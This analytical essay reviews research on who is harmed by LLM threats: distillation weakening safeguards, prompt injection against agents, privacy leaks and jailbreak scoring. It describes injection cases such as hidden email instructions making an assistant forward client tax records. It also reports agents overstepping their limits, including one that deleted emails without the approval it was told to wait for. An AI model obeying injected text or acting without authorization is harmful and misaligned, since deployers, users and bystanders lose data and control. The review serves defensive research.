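Developers and officials argue that copying also endangers people outside the system. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum says that copies keep strong coding abilities but little, if any, of the original's safety training. Neither gives any measurements. A White House memo from April, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), says that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. *Answer-then-Edit* (2026), a paper on preventing distillation, also lists a lower risk of misuse among the benefits of its method.

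If this is right, research that protects developers also protects third parties. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that copying doesn't typically put average users at risk and that the risk falls mainly on developers and service providers. But it is referring to people who use the copied service, not to third parties whom someone might harm with the copy. It also mentions that an adversary might want a coding model's abilities without its guardrails.

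The argument holds only if copied models have weaker safeguards and let people do harm that they couldn't do with models already available.

The first claim is well supported for stolen weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that safeguards are much easier to remove from models whose weights anyone can download. A thief would have the same access to stolen weights and could run the model without the developer's external filters. But the recent defense papers described above are about distillation, where the claim is harder to assess. A student model never had the teacher's safeguards to lose, so whether the claim holds depends on how distillation affects any safety training the student has of its own.

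Several experiments suggest that distillation weakens safety. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained small open models (the "students") on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to jailbreak in many languages, but the training had the opposite effect. The jailbreak success rate against one student rose from 5.7% to 8.3%, compared with 3.1% against o1-mini. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that even distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the caution that kept the teacher's answers safe.

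None of these experiments reproduces a large company's copying campaign, and a company that copies a model can add its own safety training afterwards. Distillation can also pass on safe behavior when that is the aim. *SafeSteer* (2026) used it to teach models to refuse harmful requests but not harmless ones. Careless distillation could therefore plausibly weaken safeguards, but it would not necessarily do so.

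Evidence for the second claim is thinner. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that, in one hazardous field, training open models on a safeguarded model's output closed about 40% of the gap in harmful ability between them and an unrestricted leading model. This comes closest to measuring the danger to third parties. But the researchers, from Anthropic, Scale AI and the research program MATS, were deliberately trying to produce harmful ability, and a company that wants a better coding assistant might produce much less of it.

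There is also some evidence of how people use models trained on American output. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents for a story that AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The story describes one of the uses that Anthropic warns about, but it doesn't measure any harm or establish that the researchers needed American models.

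In a proper test, researchers would train two versions of the same model, one on a leading model's answers and the other on a similar amount of data from legitimate sources. They would then compare how often each version complies with dangerous requests and how much useful help it gives. They would also need to compare both with the best models anyone can already download, because a copy that is no more dangerous than those adds little risk. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) made a similar comparison for a different purpose, measuring the worst-case abilities of a model the company planned to release openly against those of existing models.

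The test would then have to be repeated with a defense against distillation in place. Defense papers usually show that the copy gets worse at tasks such as school mathematics, which doesn't establish whether it also becomes less dangerous. No published paper appears to report the whole test. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation check whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities, but not whether traits such as safety carry over. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is one such evaluation, since it doesn't score safeguards.

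## Prompt injection: harm to deployers and users

Prompt injection mainly harms the people and organizations that use a model, whereas copying a model mainly harms the company that trained it. Suppose an accounting firm runs an AI assistant that reads its employees' email. An employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, one of which comes from a stranger and contains hidden instructions. The assistant follows them and forwards a client's tax records to the stranger.

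The stranger could not open those records, but the assistant could, because the firm had given it access. A hijacked agent can misuse only the access it has, which is mostly to the files, accounts and money of its deployer or user, so they are usually the victims. Here the firm (the deployer) loses confidential records and perhaps a client, and the employee (the user) could lose private messages from the same inbox. The client, a third party, is also harmed.

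The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example and treats attacks on agents separately from criminals' use of agents to attack others. It also outlines what each party can do: developers can train models to resist injected instructions, deployers can limit what an agent can open and whom it can write to, and users can decide how much access to grant. The accounting firm could have kept the records from leaving the firm by letting its assistant write only to approved addresses.

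### The claim that research neglects deployers

In April 2026, Zhang and Jiang argued that research on agent safety concentrates on crimes that agents might commit against outsiders and overlooks harm to whoever deploys the agent, whom they call the "owner". An agent causes "owner-harm" if at least one of its actions causes the owner to be worse off than before the agent acted. The harm is direct if the agent itself is the immediate cause and indirect if an attacker manipulates the agent, as in prompt injection.

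The definition of owner-harm doesn't require an attacker, so it would cover a case mentioned in *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). A security researcher at Meta told an agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for approval, but the agent deleted emails anyway.

Zhang and Jiang divide owner-harm into eight categories, with a real case or a typical pattern for each.

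| Category | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leak | Gives away passwords, keys or login tokens | Slack AI |
| Infrastructure exposure | Reveals or misconfigures the owner's systems | AI-written cloud settings that expose a database |
| Privacy exposure | Sends personal or confidential data to outsiders | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Inner circle leak | Reveals client lists, deals or strategy | Samsung employees pasting source code into ChatGPT |
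| Asset destruction | Deletes or corrupts the owner's data | Coding agents wiping live directories |
| Exfiltration via tools | Smuggles data out through tools it may use | Data smuggled out of Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Hijacking | Keeps working for an attacker | AutoGPT agents with tampered memories |
| Unauthorized autonomy | Acts without the approval it needs | Air Canada's chatbot committing the airline to refund terms |

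Most of the evidence comes from three incidents. In January 2024, Zenity Research showed that malicious calendar invitations could make Microsoft 365 Copilot forward sensitive emails to outsiders. In August 2024, PromptArmor disclosed that prompt injection could make Slack AI, the workplace messaging service's assistant, reveal secret tokens from private channels. In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted on an internal forum without authorization and exposed operational data for two hours.

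Zhang and Jiang say that the deployer bore the harm in all three cases. But the first two were demonstrations by security researchers, not known thefts, and Zhang and Jiang describe no attacker in the third. The deployer can also be hard to identify, as in the Slack case. Slack built the assistant into its product, but the private channels belonged to companies that use Slack. Zhang and Jiang treat such a company as the deployer, though one could equally call it the user.

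### What the test measured

Zhang and Jiang supported their claim by testing a defense called Nous on two existing benchmarks. Nous checks an agent's actions with fixed rules and then with an LLM. The first benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025), contains explicitly malicious tasks involving fraud, cybercrime, harassment and other harms. The person giving the task is the wrongdoer, and Zhang and Jiang describe the victims as third parties. The second benchmark, AgentDojo, gives agents ordinary office, travel and banking tasks and plants an attacker's instructions in the material they read. For comparison, Zhang and Jiang also asked a general-purpose LLM whether each action might be harmful.

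| Share of harmful cases caught | AgentHarm (176 scenarios) | AgentDojo (27 injection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Nous | 100% | 14.8% (4 tasks) |
| General-purpose LLM | 62.7% | 59.3% (16 tasks) |

The general-purpose LLM's score hardly changed on AgentDojo, which suggests that harm to owners isn't inherently harder to recognize. Zhang and Jiang therefore attribute the gap mainly to Nous's rules, which they derived from AgentHarm, where agents run scripts and open suspicious files. The agents in AgentDojo send money, write emails and update calendars, so the rules had almost nothing to match. The rules alone caught one of the 27 tasks, and the LLM inside Nous caught three more. Nous did far better, at 75.3%, on 300 owner-harm scenarios that the first author wrote after tuning it.

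The test therefore shows a weakness in one defense and doesn't measure how much attention researchers give to deployers. Rules written for one benchmark can easily fail on another with different tools, whoever the victims are. Showing that researchers neglect deployers would require counting papers or benchmarks, and one of the two benchmarks in this test already covers harm to deployers.

Even the comparison with the general-purpose LLM is less reliable than it looks. A score of 16 on only 27 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 41% to 75%. On AgentDojo, Zhang and Jiang showed the LLM the attacker's goal instead of the action the agent planned to take, which probably made the harm easier to spot. They also asked whether the action might harm "the user", although the paper is about harm to the owner.

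Zhang and Jiang's stronger argument doesn't depend on these scores. Forwarding a file to an outside address may be routine for one firm and disastrous for another, and a detector given only the action can't distinguish the two cases. To protect a deployer, it needs information about what the deployer owns, whom the deployer trusts and what the deployer has approved. Judging a request to write malware requires much less of this background. Supplying more information isn't enough, however. When Zhang and Jiang added the user's goal to Nous's input in a small trial with 12 AgentDojo tasks, it caught only 8.3% of the attacks. They think a defense has to compare the goal with the action explicitly.

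### Whom injection benchmarks name as victims

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced its benchmark almost two years before Zhang and Jiang's paper. Zhang and Jiang classify 26 of AgentDojo's 27 injection tasks as involving some form of harm to the owner and the remaining one as "other", though some of their labels, such as financial and reputational harm, are not among the eight categories. An established benchmark therefore already covered most of this harm under another name.

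AgentDojo combines the injection tasks with 97 ordinary tasks to make 629 test cases. In one, the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Software then checks whether the money moved in the simulated bank. The measured loss is close to what a real victim would suffer, much closer than in a jailbreak experiment that scores whether a chatbot wrote a forbidden letter. But the account is invented and the result is only yes or no, so losing ten dollars can count the same as losing ten thousand.

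Researchers still use AgentDojo. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with over 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), a defense paper, reports tests on both AgentDojo and AgentHarm, which cover harm to the people an agent serves and harm that malicious users might do to others, respectively.

However, Debenedetti and colleagues write mainly about harm to the user, which Zhang and Jiang reclassify as harm to the owner. The user and the owner are the same person when someone runs an agent at home, but not when a travel agency runs a booking assistant for its customers. An attacker who obtains a customer's passport details harms the customer first, though the agency may also lose business or face a legal claim. Zhang and Jiang's definition of an owner fits the agency, but they count leaked passport details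 as harm to the owner without separating the customer's loss from the agency's. The 26 tasks are therefore evidence of research on deployers and users together, not on deployers alone.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) names users as the victims throughout. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Thirty of the instructions harm the user directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking the front door, and the other 32 steal data such as medical records and search histories. Zhang and Jiang are right that these early benchmarks don't model the deployer as a distinct party, even though deployers could suffer many of the harms they test.

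Two benchmarks from 2026 sort attacks by victim. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced StakeBench, which covers agents that shop online. They say that no earlier prompt injection benchmark attributed harm to the party that bears it. StakeBench has separate categories for the user, the sellers and the shopping platform, but none for the deployer. The sellers and the platform are third parties, since neither deployed the agent nor gave it a task.

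*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating deployers from users. It tests agents that keep memories between sessions. For example, an agent might store a false rule about who should receive expense payments and apply it weeks later. The benchmark divides victims into users, "workspace/project owners" and external stakeholders. Attacks on workspace owners include corrupting code or data, weakening policies and wasting computing resources.

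| Benchmark and agent | Attacks on users that succeed | Attacks on workspace owners that succeed | Attacks on third parties that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StakeBench, NanoBrowser | 49.5% | No category | 60.0% (sellers), 48.2% (platform) |
| StakeBench, BrowserUse | 50.5% | No category | 56.7% (sellers), 46.1% (platform) |
| MemHarmBench, OpenClaw | 79.0% | 64.6% | 79.6% |
| MemHarmBench, Claude Code | 64.2% | 51.1% | 64.2% |

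The two benchmarks' percentages aren't comparable, because MemHarmBench's include only cases in which the agent had already stored the attacker's rule. Its lower figures for workspace owners depend on the choice of attacks, so they don't mean that owners are safer. Attacks that disrupt operations or waste resources succeeded only about 35% of the time, while attacks that corrupt code, data or settings succeeded about 85% of the time. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe their scores as stand-ins for potential harm, not measurements of real consequences.

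How visible an attack is also depends on the victim. In StakeBench, attacks on users disrupted the requested task in about 19% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% for attacks on sellers. A user whose order arrives as expected may not notice that the agent also gave away a home address. In MemHarmBench, the agent made the choice the attacker wanted, finished the task and showed no unusual behavior in about 56% of the cases where it had stored the rule.

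Naming the victim is still not standard practice. *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026), a prompt injection benchmark, sorts harm into types such as financial, privacy and security harm. A financial loss would get the same label whether it fell on the employee, the firm or a client.

There are few counts of prompt injection papers. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found 41 papers on defenses against prompt injection in a search that ended in October 2025 and excluded work on jailbreaks. The search used three phrases on Google Scholar, so it probably missed some papers, and the 41 include defenses for LLMs in general as well as for agents. The survey of jailbreak safeguards in Zhang's count cites 58 defense papers, but the two surveys selected papers differently, so these figures can't establish which subject gets more attention. Still, 41 defense papers strongly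 suggest that prompt injection is not neglected. No published count appears to separate injection papers about harm to deployers from those about harm to users.

### When the deployer works against the user

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that developers and deployers may steer agents toward their own interests at the user's expense, and that US law doesn't currently require them to disclose these conflicts of interest. They question the usual assumption in injection research that an agent would serve its user properly if outsiders left it alone.

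The brief's main example is Amazon. In April 2025 Amazon introduced an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 it made the agent part of "Alexa for Shopping", which recommends products using a person's shopping history, preferences and audio data. According to the brief, Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app, collect data on their purchases from competitors and favor its advertising partners. Amazon doesn't tell shoppers how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives. This is evidence of a conflict of interest, but the brief doesn't show that the agent gives worse recommendations.

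The brief also gives the hypothetical example of a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones. AgentDojo includes a very similar case, where an attacker gets the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The user overpays in both cases, but only the AgentDojo case fits the usual threat model, because the instruction comes from an outsider.

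In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They study sellers who plant instructions in their product information so that a customer's agent will promote the product. They assume that the agent itself is benign, and they distinguish their work from studies in which the assistant has been given a promotional goal. In their experiments, LLMs played the customers and decided whether to accept the agent's proposal. The planted instructions raised acceptance of the seller's product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments, though real customers might be harder to persuade.

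A defense against injection can also give the deployer more power over users. Some developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority over instructions from users and outsiders. This helps the accounting firm when a stranger writes to its assistant. But *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a paper on sponsored recommendations, argues that the same priority makes models act on a deployer's hint to favor a sponsor. It reports that users of twelve LLMs could defeat the sponsorship with a request about thirty tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Debenedetti and colleagues define direct prompt injection as user input that overrides the deployer's instructions. By that definition, a customer who asks for an unbiased comparison could count as the attacker, much like a person who evades facial recognition.

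Security researchers have sometimes taken a broader view. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) analyzed 268 plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services such as flight search. They grouped possible attacks by pairs of parties: plugins and users, plugins and the platform, and plugins and other plugins. Their attacks on users include commercial steering, such as recommending a business partner's services or showing the flights that earn the plugin the most money. However, they have no pair for the platform and its users, so they leave out the possibility of OpenAI steering its own customers.

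OpenAI thanked Iqbal and colleagues but said that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were also at risk. OpenAI has since replaced plugins with a similar feature called Actions.

Security researchers have reasons to leave deployers out of their threat models. A deployer is entitled to configure its own product, and shops promoted their own goods long before AI. An experiment on disloyal agents also has to define what a loyal agent would have given the user, which is harder than checking whether money reached an attacker's account. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel agents that earn commissions, treats this as an auditing problem. It points out that a company's usual test, whether the customer booked, can't distinguish a better match from a more profitable one, and that no platform publishes a measure of how well its recommendations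 serve users.

In legal scholarship, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users a duty of loyalty, and that a conflict of interest breaches it even if no harm results. Correcting an agent's behavior might improve its answers, but the developer would still have the same incentive in its next decision. An attack success rate can't measure this kind of breach because there may be no single event to score.

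Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers of consumer agents, starting with fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships, avoid steering that materially undermines users' interests, and get users' consent before using their data for other purposes or taking certain high-stakes actions. They argue that disclosure alone would do little, since users can't see the options an agent rejected. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the detriment of users, but it was still a discussion draft when their brief appeared in August.

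## Privacy leaks: harm to users and to people in the data

A privacy leak harms the person the information describes, who may never have used the model. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to help his sister with her gambling debts. If the conversation leaks, it embarrasses him, a user, and exposes her, a third party. Prompt injection can cause such a leak, but personal information can also leak from a model's training data or a company's stored chats, sometimes without an attacker.

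The most direct evidence on victims in LLM security comes from privacy research. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) collected 1,322 papers on privacy in AI from eight leading conferences (three on security, three on machine learning and two on language processing) between 2016 and 2025. They divided leaks into five types, named the victim of each, and used GPT-4.1 to assign every paper to a type. The model chose the right type for 96% of a sample of 50 papers.

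### Five types of leak

| Type of leak | Example | Victim | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A model repeats a phone number from a web page it learned from | User or third party | 48.4% |
| Stored conversations | A company leaves a database of chats open to the internet | User | 43.6% |
| Inference of personal attributes | A model works out where a stranger took a photo | Third party | 5.8% |
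| Agents and context | An assistant puts a secret into an email to the wrong people | User | 2.0% |
| Aggregation of public facts | A search tool finds the name of a stranger's pet | Third party | 0.2% |

The victim here is whoever's data comes out, and Mireshghallah and Li call third parties "bystanders".

Training data leaks because models memorize some of the text they learn from. This can harm people who appear on web pages, as well as users, since developers train on conversations too. These leaks include membership inference, which reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. Even that can be sensitive. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Disclosure* that anyone who learns that a person's record helped train a model on hospital data also learns that the person was a patient.

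Stored conversations can leak without the model being directly involved. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found an open database belonging to DeepSeek with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. Mireshghallah and Li also count data that users hand over without understanding the terms. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic began using consumers' chats for training unless they opted out, and extended how long it keeps those chats from 30 days to five years. In such cases the user may need protection from the developer, a possibility that most prompt injection research leaves out.

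An agent can leak information by misjudging who should see it. In the talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (2025), Mireshghallah describes a live demonstration in which OpenAI had ChatGPT organize a Secret Santa, where people give each other presents anonymously. ChatGPT wrote an email that revealed everyone's gifts to everyone and reminded them to keep the gifts a surprise.

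Inference and aggregation mostly affect people who have no contact with the AI. Inference means working out something nobody stated, and aggregation means finding and combining scattered public facts. In one test, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat, the kind of fact websites ask for when someone forgets a password.

Adding up Mireshghallah and Li's shares by victim, which their study doesn't do, gives 45.6% of papers on leaks that harm only users, 6.0% on leaks that harm only third parties, and 48.4% on leaks that can harm both. Users are possible victims in 94.0% of the papers and third parties in 54.4%. The study doesn't divide the 48.4% any further, so harm to third parties could be a small part of privacy research or more than half of it, depending on whose information is in the training data.

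### How reliable the victim shares are

The study assigns victims to types of leak, not to individual papers. To label the papers, Mireshghallah and Li matched each type with a list of research topics. The topics for leaks of stored conversations include federated learning, in which many devices or organizations train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Federated learning dates from 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the study covers deep learning in general. A paper on hospitals that jointly train a model to read scans would therefore probably count as research on leaks of stored conversations, with users as the victims, although it protects patients.

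Research on protecting chatbot users is probably much less common than the 43.6% suggests. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) took 228 papers from the relevant categories of four surveys on LLM privacy. Only 31 (14%) dealt with protecting what a user sends to an LLM. The two studies selected papers differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

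The largest type also includes harm to other groups. It covers model theft, which harms developers, but the study doesn't report how many papers in this type are about theft. It also covers "attribute inference attacks", even though inference of personal attributes is a separate type. The term can mean learning about people in the training data or working out facts about a text's author. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) attributes such attacks mainly to a model's reasoning, not its memory. Some research on inference may therefore be counted in the largest type's 48.4%, which would make the 5.8% for inference too low.

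Labelling errors matter little for the two large types but could change the counts for the small ones a lot. An error rate of 4% would mean about 53 mislabelled papers in the whole collection, while agents and aggregation together account for only about 29 papers, and aggregation alone for two or three.

A paper's topic also doesn't establish who benefits. Training models with differential privacy is one topic in the largest type. But Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) point out in *What's Privacy Good for?* that a hiring system trained this way can still infer secrets about job candidates. The technique protects the people in the training data, while the finished system can harm other third parties.

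Ganesh and colleagues found a similar gap between research and use. None of the 11 publicly available tools they examined for protecting what people type into chatbots used differential privacy, although it is prominent in the 31 papers they reviewed. A developer could still use it in training, which this comparison wouldn't detect. Nearly half of the tools ran a model locally, and the others removed sensitive details or relied on protected hardware. More than half of the papers didn't discuss their method's limitations, so even research about users can give users a false sense of security.

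### Membership inference: many attacks, few defenses

Zhang counted 43 attacks and 8 defenses in a survey of membership inference against LLMs. Zhang also lists two surveys of membership inference against machine learning in general, and the imbalance is smaller in both. The 2022 survey has 64 attacks and 35 defenses, and the 2024 survey, which is limited to federated learning, has 24 attacks and 15 defenses. A third survey, which is about defenses, has 17 attacks and 54 defenses.

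Not all of the 43 attack papers demonstrate a real danger. According to Zhang, the survey on LLMs describes a surge of attack papers after the release of the GPT models and criticizes many of them for claiming strong results despite weak methods. Mireshghallah and Li say that membership inference has had limited success against a model's main training data. Developers train on enormous amounts of text and usually show the model each item only a few times, which leaves little trace of any one record.

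Even a successful attack may do little harm. Experiments measure how often the attacker correctly guesses whether a record was in the training data. A correct guess about a patient's file can reveal an illness, but a correct guess about a public web page may reveal nothing private. A writer could use the same technique to find out whether a company trained a model on their book. The "attacker" would then be the person with a grievance, as in the research on avoiding facial recognition.

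The count of eight defense papers probably understates how much research protects people in the data. It covers only the defenses that one survey cites. General methods such as differential privacy also make membership inference harder, and differential privacy alone has a large literature.

### Why two types dominate

Mireshghallah and Li argue that the two large types dominate because established technical communities have spent years on differential privacy, federated learning, encrypted computation and running models on people's own devices. Apart from differential privacy, these methods mainly keep data away from a central server. But most LLM companies collect data centrally and will probably continue to, so Mireshghallah and Li want more methods that protect people under those conditions.

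Differences between conferences fit this explanation. Inference, agents and aggregation together make up 4.4% of privacy papers at the machine-learning conferences, 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language-processing conferences. Since the overall share is 8.0%, the machine-learning conferences must have supplied roughly 60% to 77% of the collection. The overall figures therefore reflect machine-learning research more than security research, where these types are about three times as common.

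The choice of conferences also leaves out those where researchers study people directly, such as CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. In an interview for Help Net Security's *Most AI privacy research looks the wrong way*, Mireshghallah said that technical researchers often dismiss privacy work on human behavior as non-technical and rarely read the journals and conference papers where it appears. If so, some of the missing research exists outside the collection, though the interview gives no figures for how much.

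A concentration of papers may be justified, because mature methods can need years of further work before anyone can use them. *PANOPTICON* (2026) notes that differential privacy makes models worse and that homomorphic encryption takes too much computation to use at scale. These serious obstacles are also reasons to continue the research. If a company could efficiently run a chatbot on encrypted messages, a database like DeepSeek's would contain no readable chats, and users wouldn't have to change their behavior. Mireshghallah and Li accept that such methods could in principle prevent these leaks.

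They also accept that research on training data addresses a real danger when it studies fine-tuning, which uses smaller datasets and repeats them more often. They consider the risk from a model's main training exaggerated. They cite a study in which fine-tuning raised the rate of memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%. Companies often fine-tune models on data from users, so leaks of this data can harm the same people as leaked chats.

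Mireshghallah and Li want researchers to move to other topics. Zhang's argument about older subjects supports a narrower criticism, that membership inference now needs better defenses more than further attacks.

A count of papers can't show whether research effort is in the wrong place, because it doesn't measure how much harm each type of leak causes. Mireshghallah has offered to bet that memorization won't be where privacy risks appear. The talk also cites a test in which the leak rate of a model with access to stored personal data rose from zero to 20% over 50 queries. The test shows that agents can leak a lot, but not that these leaks harm more people than leaked training data or stolen chats.

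Veitch, Shem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Privacy, Neglecting Harms*, started from harm by identifying 257 privacy incidents in news articles published in 2024 in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one, an app that gave drivers feedback passed their driving data to a broker, who sold it to an insurer, which raised premiums. Encrypting the data on its way to the insurer would not have prevented the harm, which came from how the insurer used it. Veitch and colleagues conclude that privacy technologies often protect data while still allowing the harmful use. They also found that the organizations best placed to prevent the harm had the least incentive to do so.

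These incidents involve all kinds of digital technology, and news coverage favors unusual stories. Veitch and colleagues also excluded data breaches, so their sample can't be used to compare the harm from stolen chats with the harm from inference or aggregation.

KC and colleagues describe a hypothetical harm that would be even harder to find in a count of attacks. A cancer survivor, who has a legal right not to tell insurers about the illness, discusses it with a chatbot that remembers past conversations. When the chatbot later helps with an insurance form, it doesn't mention cancer but refers to regular hospital visits, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. The user suffers a loss even though there was no attack and every step in the example was lawful.

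### New work on inference and aggregation

Research on the neglected types has grown since the count. The clearest sign is *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 58 studies of assistants that affect people other than their main user. Five of the studies appeared in 2023 and 2024, 15 in 2025 and 38 in 2026, although the search ended in September. Privacy is only one of the risks the review covers. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, compares its coverage with that of five earlier works, so the topic already has several overviews.

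The review by Chen, Lu and colleagues also suggests that counting only users as victims of leaks through agents is too narrow. It recorded 123 cases of another person's involvement with an assistant and classified 23 (18.7%) as indirect, meaning that the person never operated the assistant. But the "direct" cases include 41 people who only communicated with the main user through the assistant, for example by receiving its emails. If those people also count as third parties, the total rises to 64, or 52%. Some of them may have had their own assistants, so 52% is an upper estimate. The review selected studies because they involved other people, so it can't show how common such harm is in agent research as a whole.

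New experiments on inference and aggregation have come close to measuring the loss a real victim would suffer. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could identify the people behind pseudonymous online profiles. To avoid exposing anyone, they used the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and removed the identifying details before the test. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

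Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their names are probably easier to identify than people who try to stay hidden. They also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, from a collection that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. In both tests, the stated victim is the person who would lose their anonymity, and the experiment measures whether they lose it.

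Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured aggregation in *Profiling for Pennies*. Given a few basic facts about a person, such as a name and employer, their system built profiles with over 90% factual accuracy in less than ten minutes for under $3. They say earlier research concentrated on what models memorize, which is consistent with the shares Mireshghallah and Li report.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes a defense meant to stop LLMs from inferring characteristics such as age, location and gender from people's writing. The paper calls the people who wrote the texts "users", but they may not have used the LLM that analyzes their writing. A count based on the paper's wording would therefore misclassify some third parties as users.

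These papers show that the field is changing, but they can't yet have changed the ten-year totals much. Inference, agents and aggregation account for about 106 of the 1,322 papers, or 8%. To raise their combined share to 20%, researchers would have to publish nearly 200 more papers on them at the same conferences and none on the two large types. Many of the new papers, including 30 of the 58 studies on assistants, are preprints, which the original count excludes because it covers only conference papers. No updated count appears to exist. A count for 2026 alone would be more informative than a new total because it would show what researchers are working on now.

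People whose information is public can do little with these findings. They can stop posting, but they can't easily make a university or former employer delete old pages about them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose measures for LLM companies and the organizations that publish the information, as well as for individuals. They also studied cases in which AI search tools still showed personal details after the original posts were deleted, and reported the problems to the platforms. Some platforms didn't reply, two asked for more information, and only one indicated that it intended to act.

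## Jailbreaks: third parties in the requests, company rules in the scores

The requests in jailbreak experiments mostly describe harm to third parties, but the scores measure whether a model breaks its developer's rules. Because of this mismatch, jailbreak papers affect the overall count more than any other group does. Six were enough to reverse the result for the ten invented papers, and there are many real jailbreak papers.

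### Attack success rate

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. If a researcher tries ten requests for scam letters five times each, and the chatbot writes a letter in 10 of the 50 attempts, the attack success rate is 20%.

Some researchers count requests instead of attempts. If one letter is enough for a request to count as a success, and the ten letters came from six of the ten requests, the same output gives a success rate of 60%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one method succeeded if any of 392 replies was harmful, while its rival had only one reply per request. A model that complies 1% of the time has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries.

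A "judge", usually another LLM, decides which replies count as successes, and its mistakes affect the reported success rate. If a model complies half the time, and the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones, the reported rate will average 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give an example in which two equally safe systems score 60% and 46% on average, although the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each.

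Even a perfect judge would only determine what the model wrote. According to *HarmProfile* (2026), safety evaluation centers on whether the model refuses, complies or completes a harmful objective. The score doesn't measure what happens to a victim afterwards.

### Who would be harmed by the requests

Three of the best-known collections of test requests date from 2023 and 2024. AdvBench, the oldest, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Its creators wrote 50 examples and had an LLM without safety restrictions generate more like them. AdvBench contains 520 instructions, many of them near-duplicates.

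In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted only 58 distinct behaviors in AdvBench. Their own benchmark has 510, 400 with only text and 110 with an image. To choose these behaviors, they had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote requests that they thought would violate laws or widely held norms. One hundred of the text requests are for copyrighted books or song lyrics.

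JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 behaviors, divided equally into ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. Fifty-five are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a competition that preceded HarmBench. Researchers still use these collections. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, lists AdvBench and JailbreakBench among its tests.

The published categories allow a rough estimate of whom the requests would harm. A category goes under third parties if acting on the model's answer would normally hurt someone other than the person asking, and under the user if relying on the answer would hurt the person asking. Categories that could involve either go in a separate column. The last column is for categories in which an answer might break a company's policy without hurting anyone, and for items too unclear to assign.

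| Benchmark | Items | Third parties | Third parties or user | User | Policy only or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (part) | 170 | 107 (63%) | 55 | 0 | 8 |
| HarmBench (text) | 400 | 322 (81%) | 56 | 0 | 22 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 60 (60%) | 20 | 10 | 10 |

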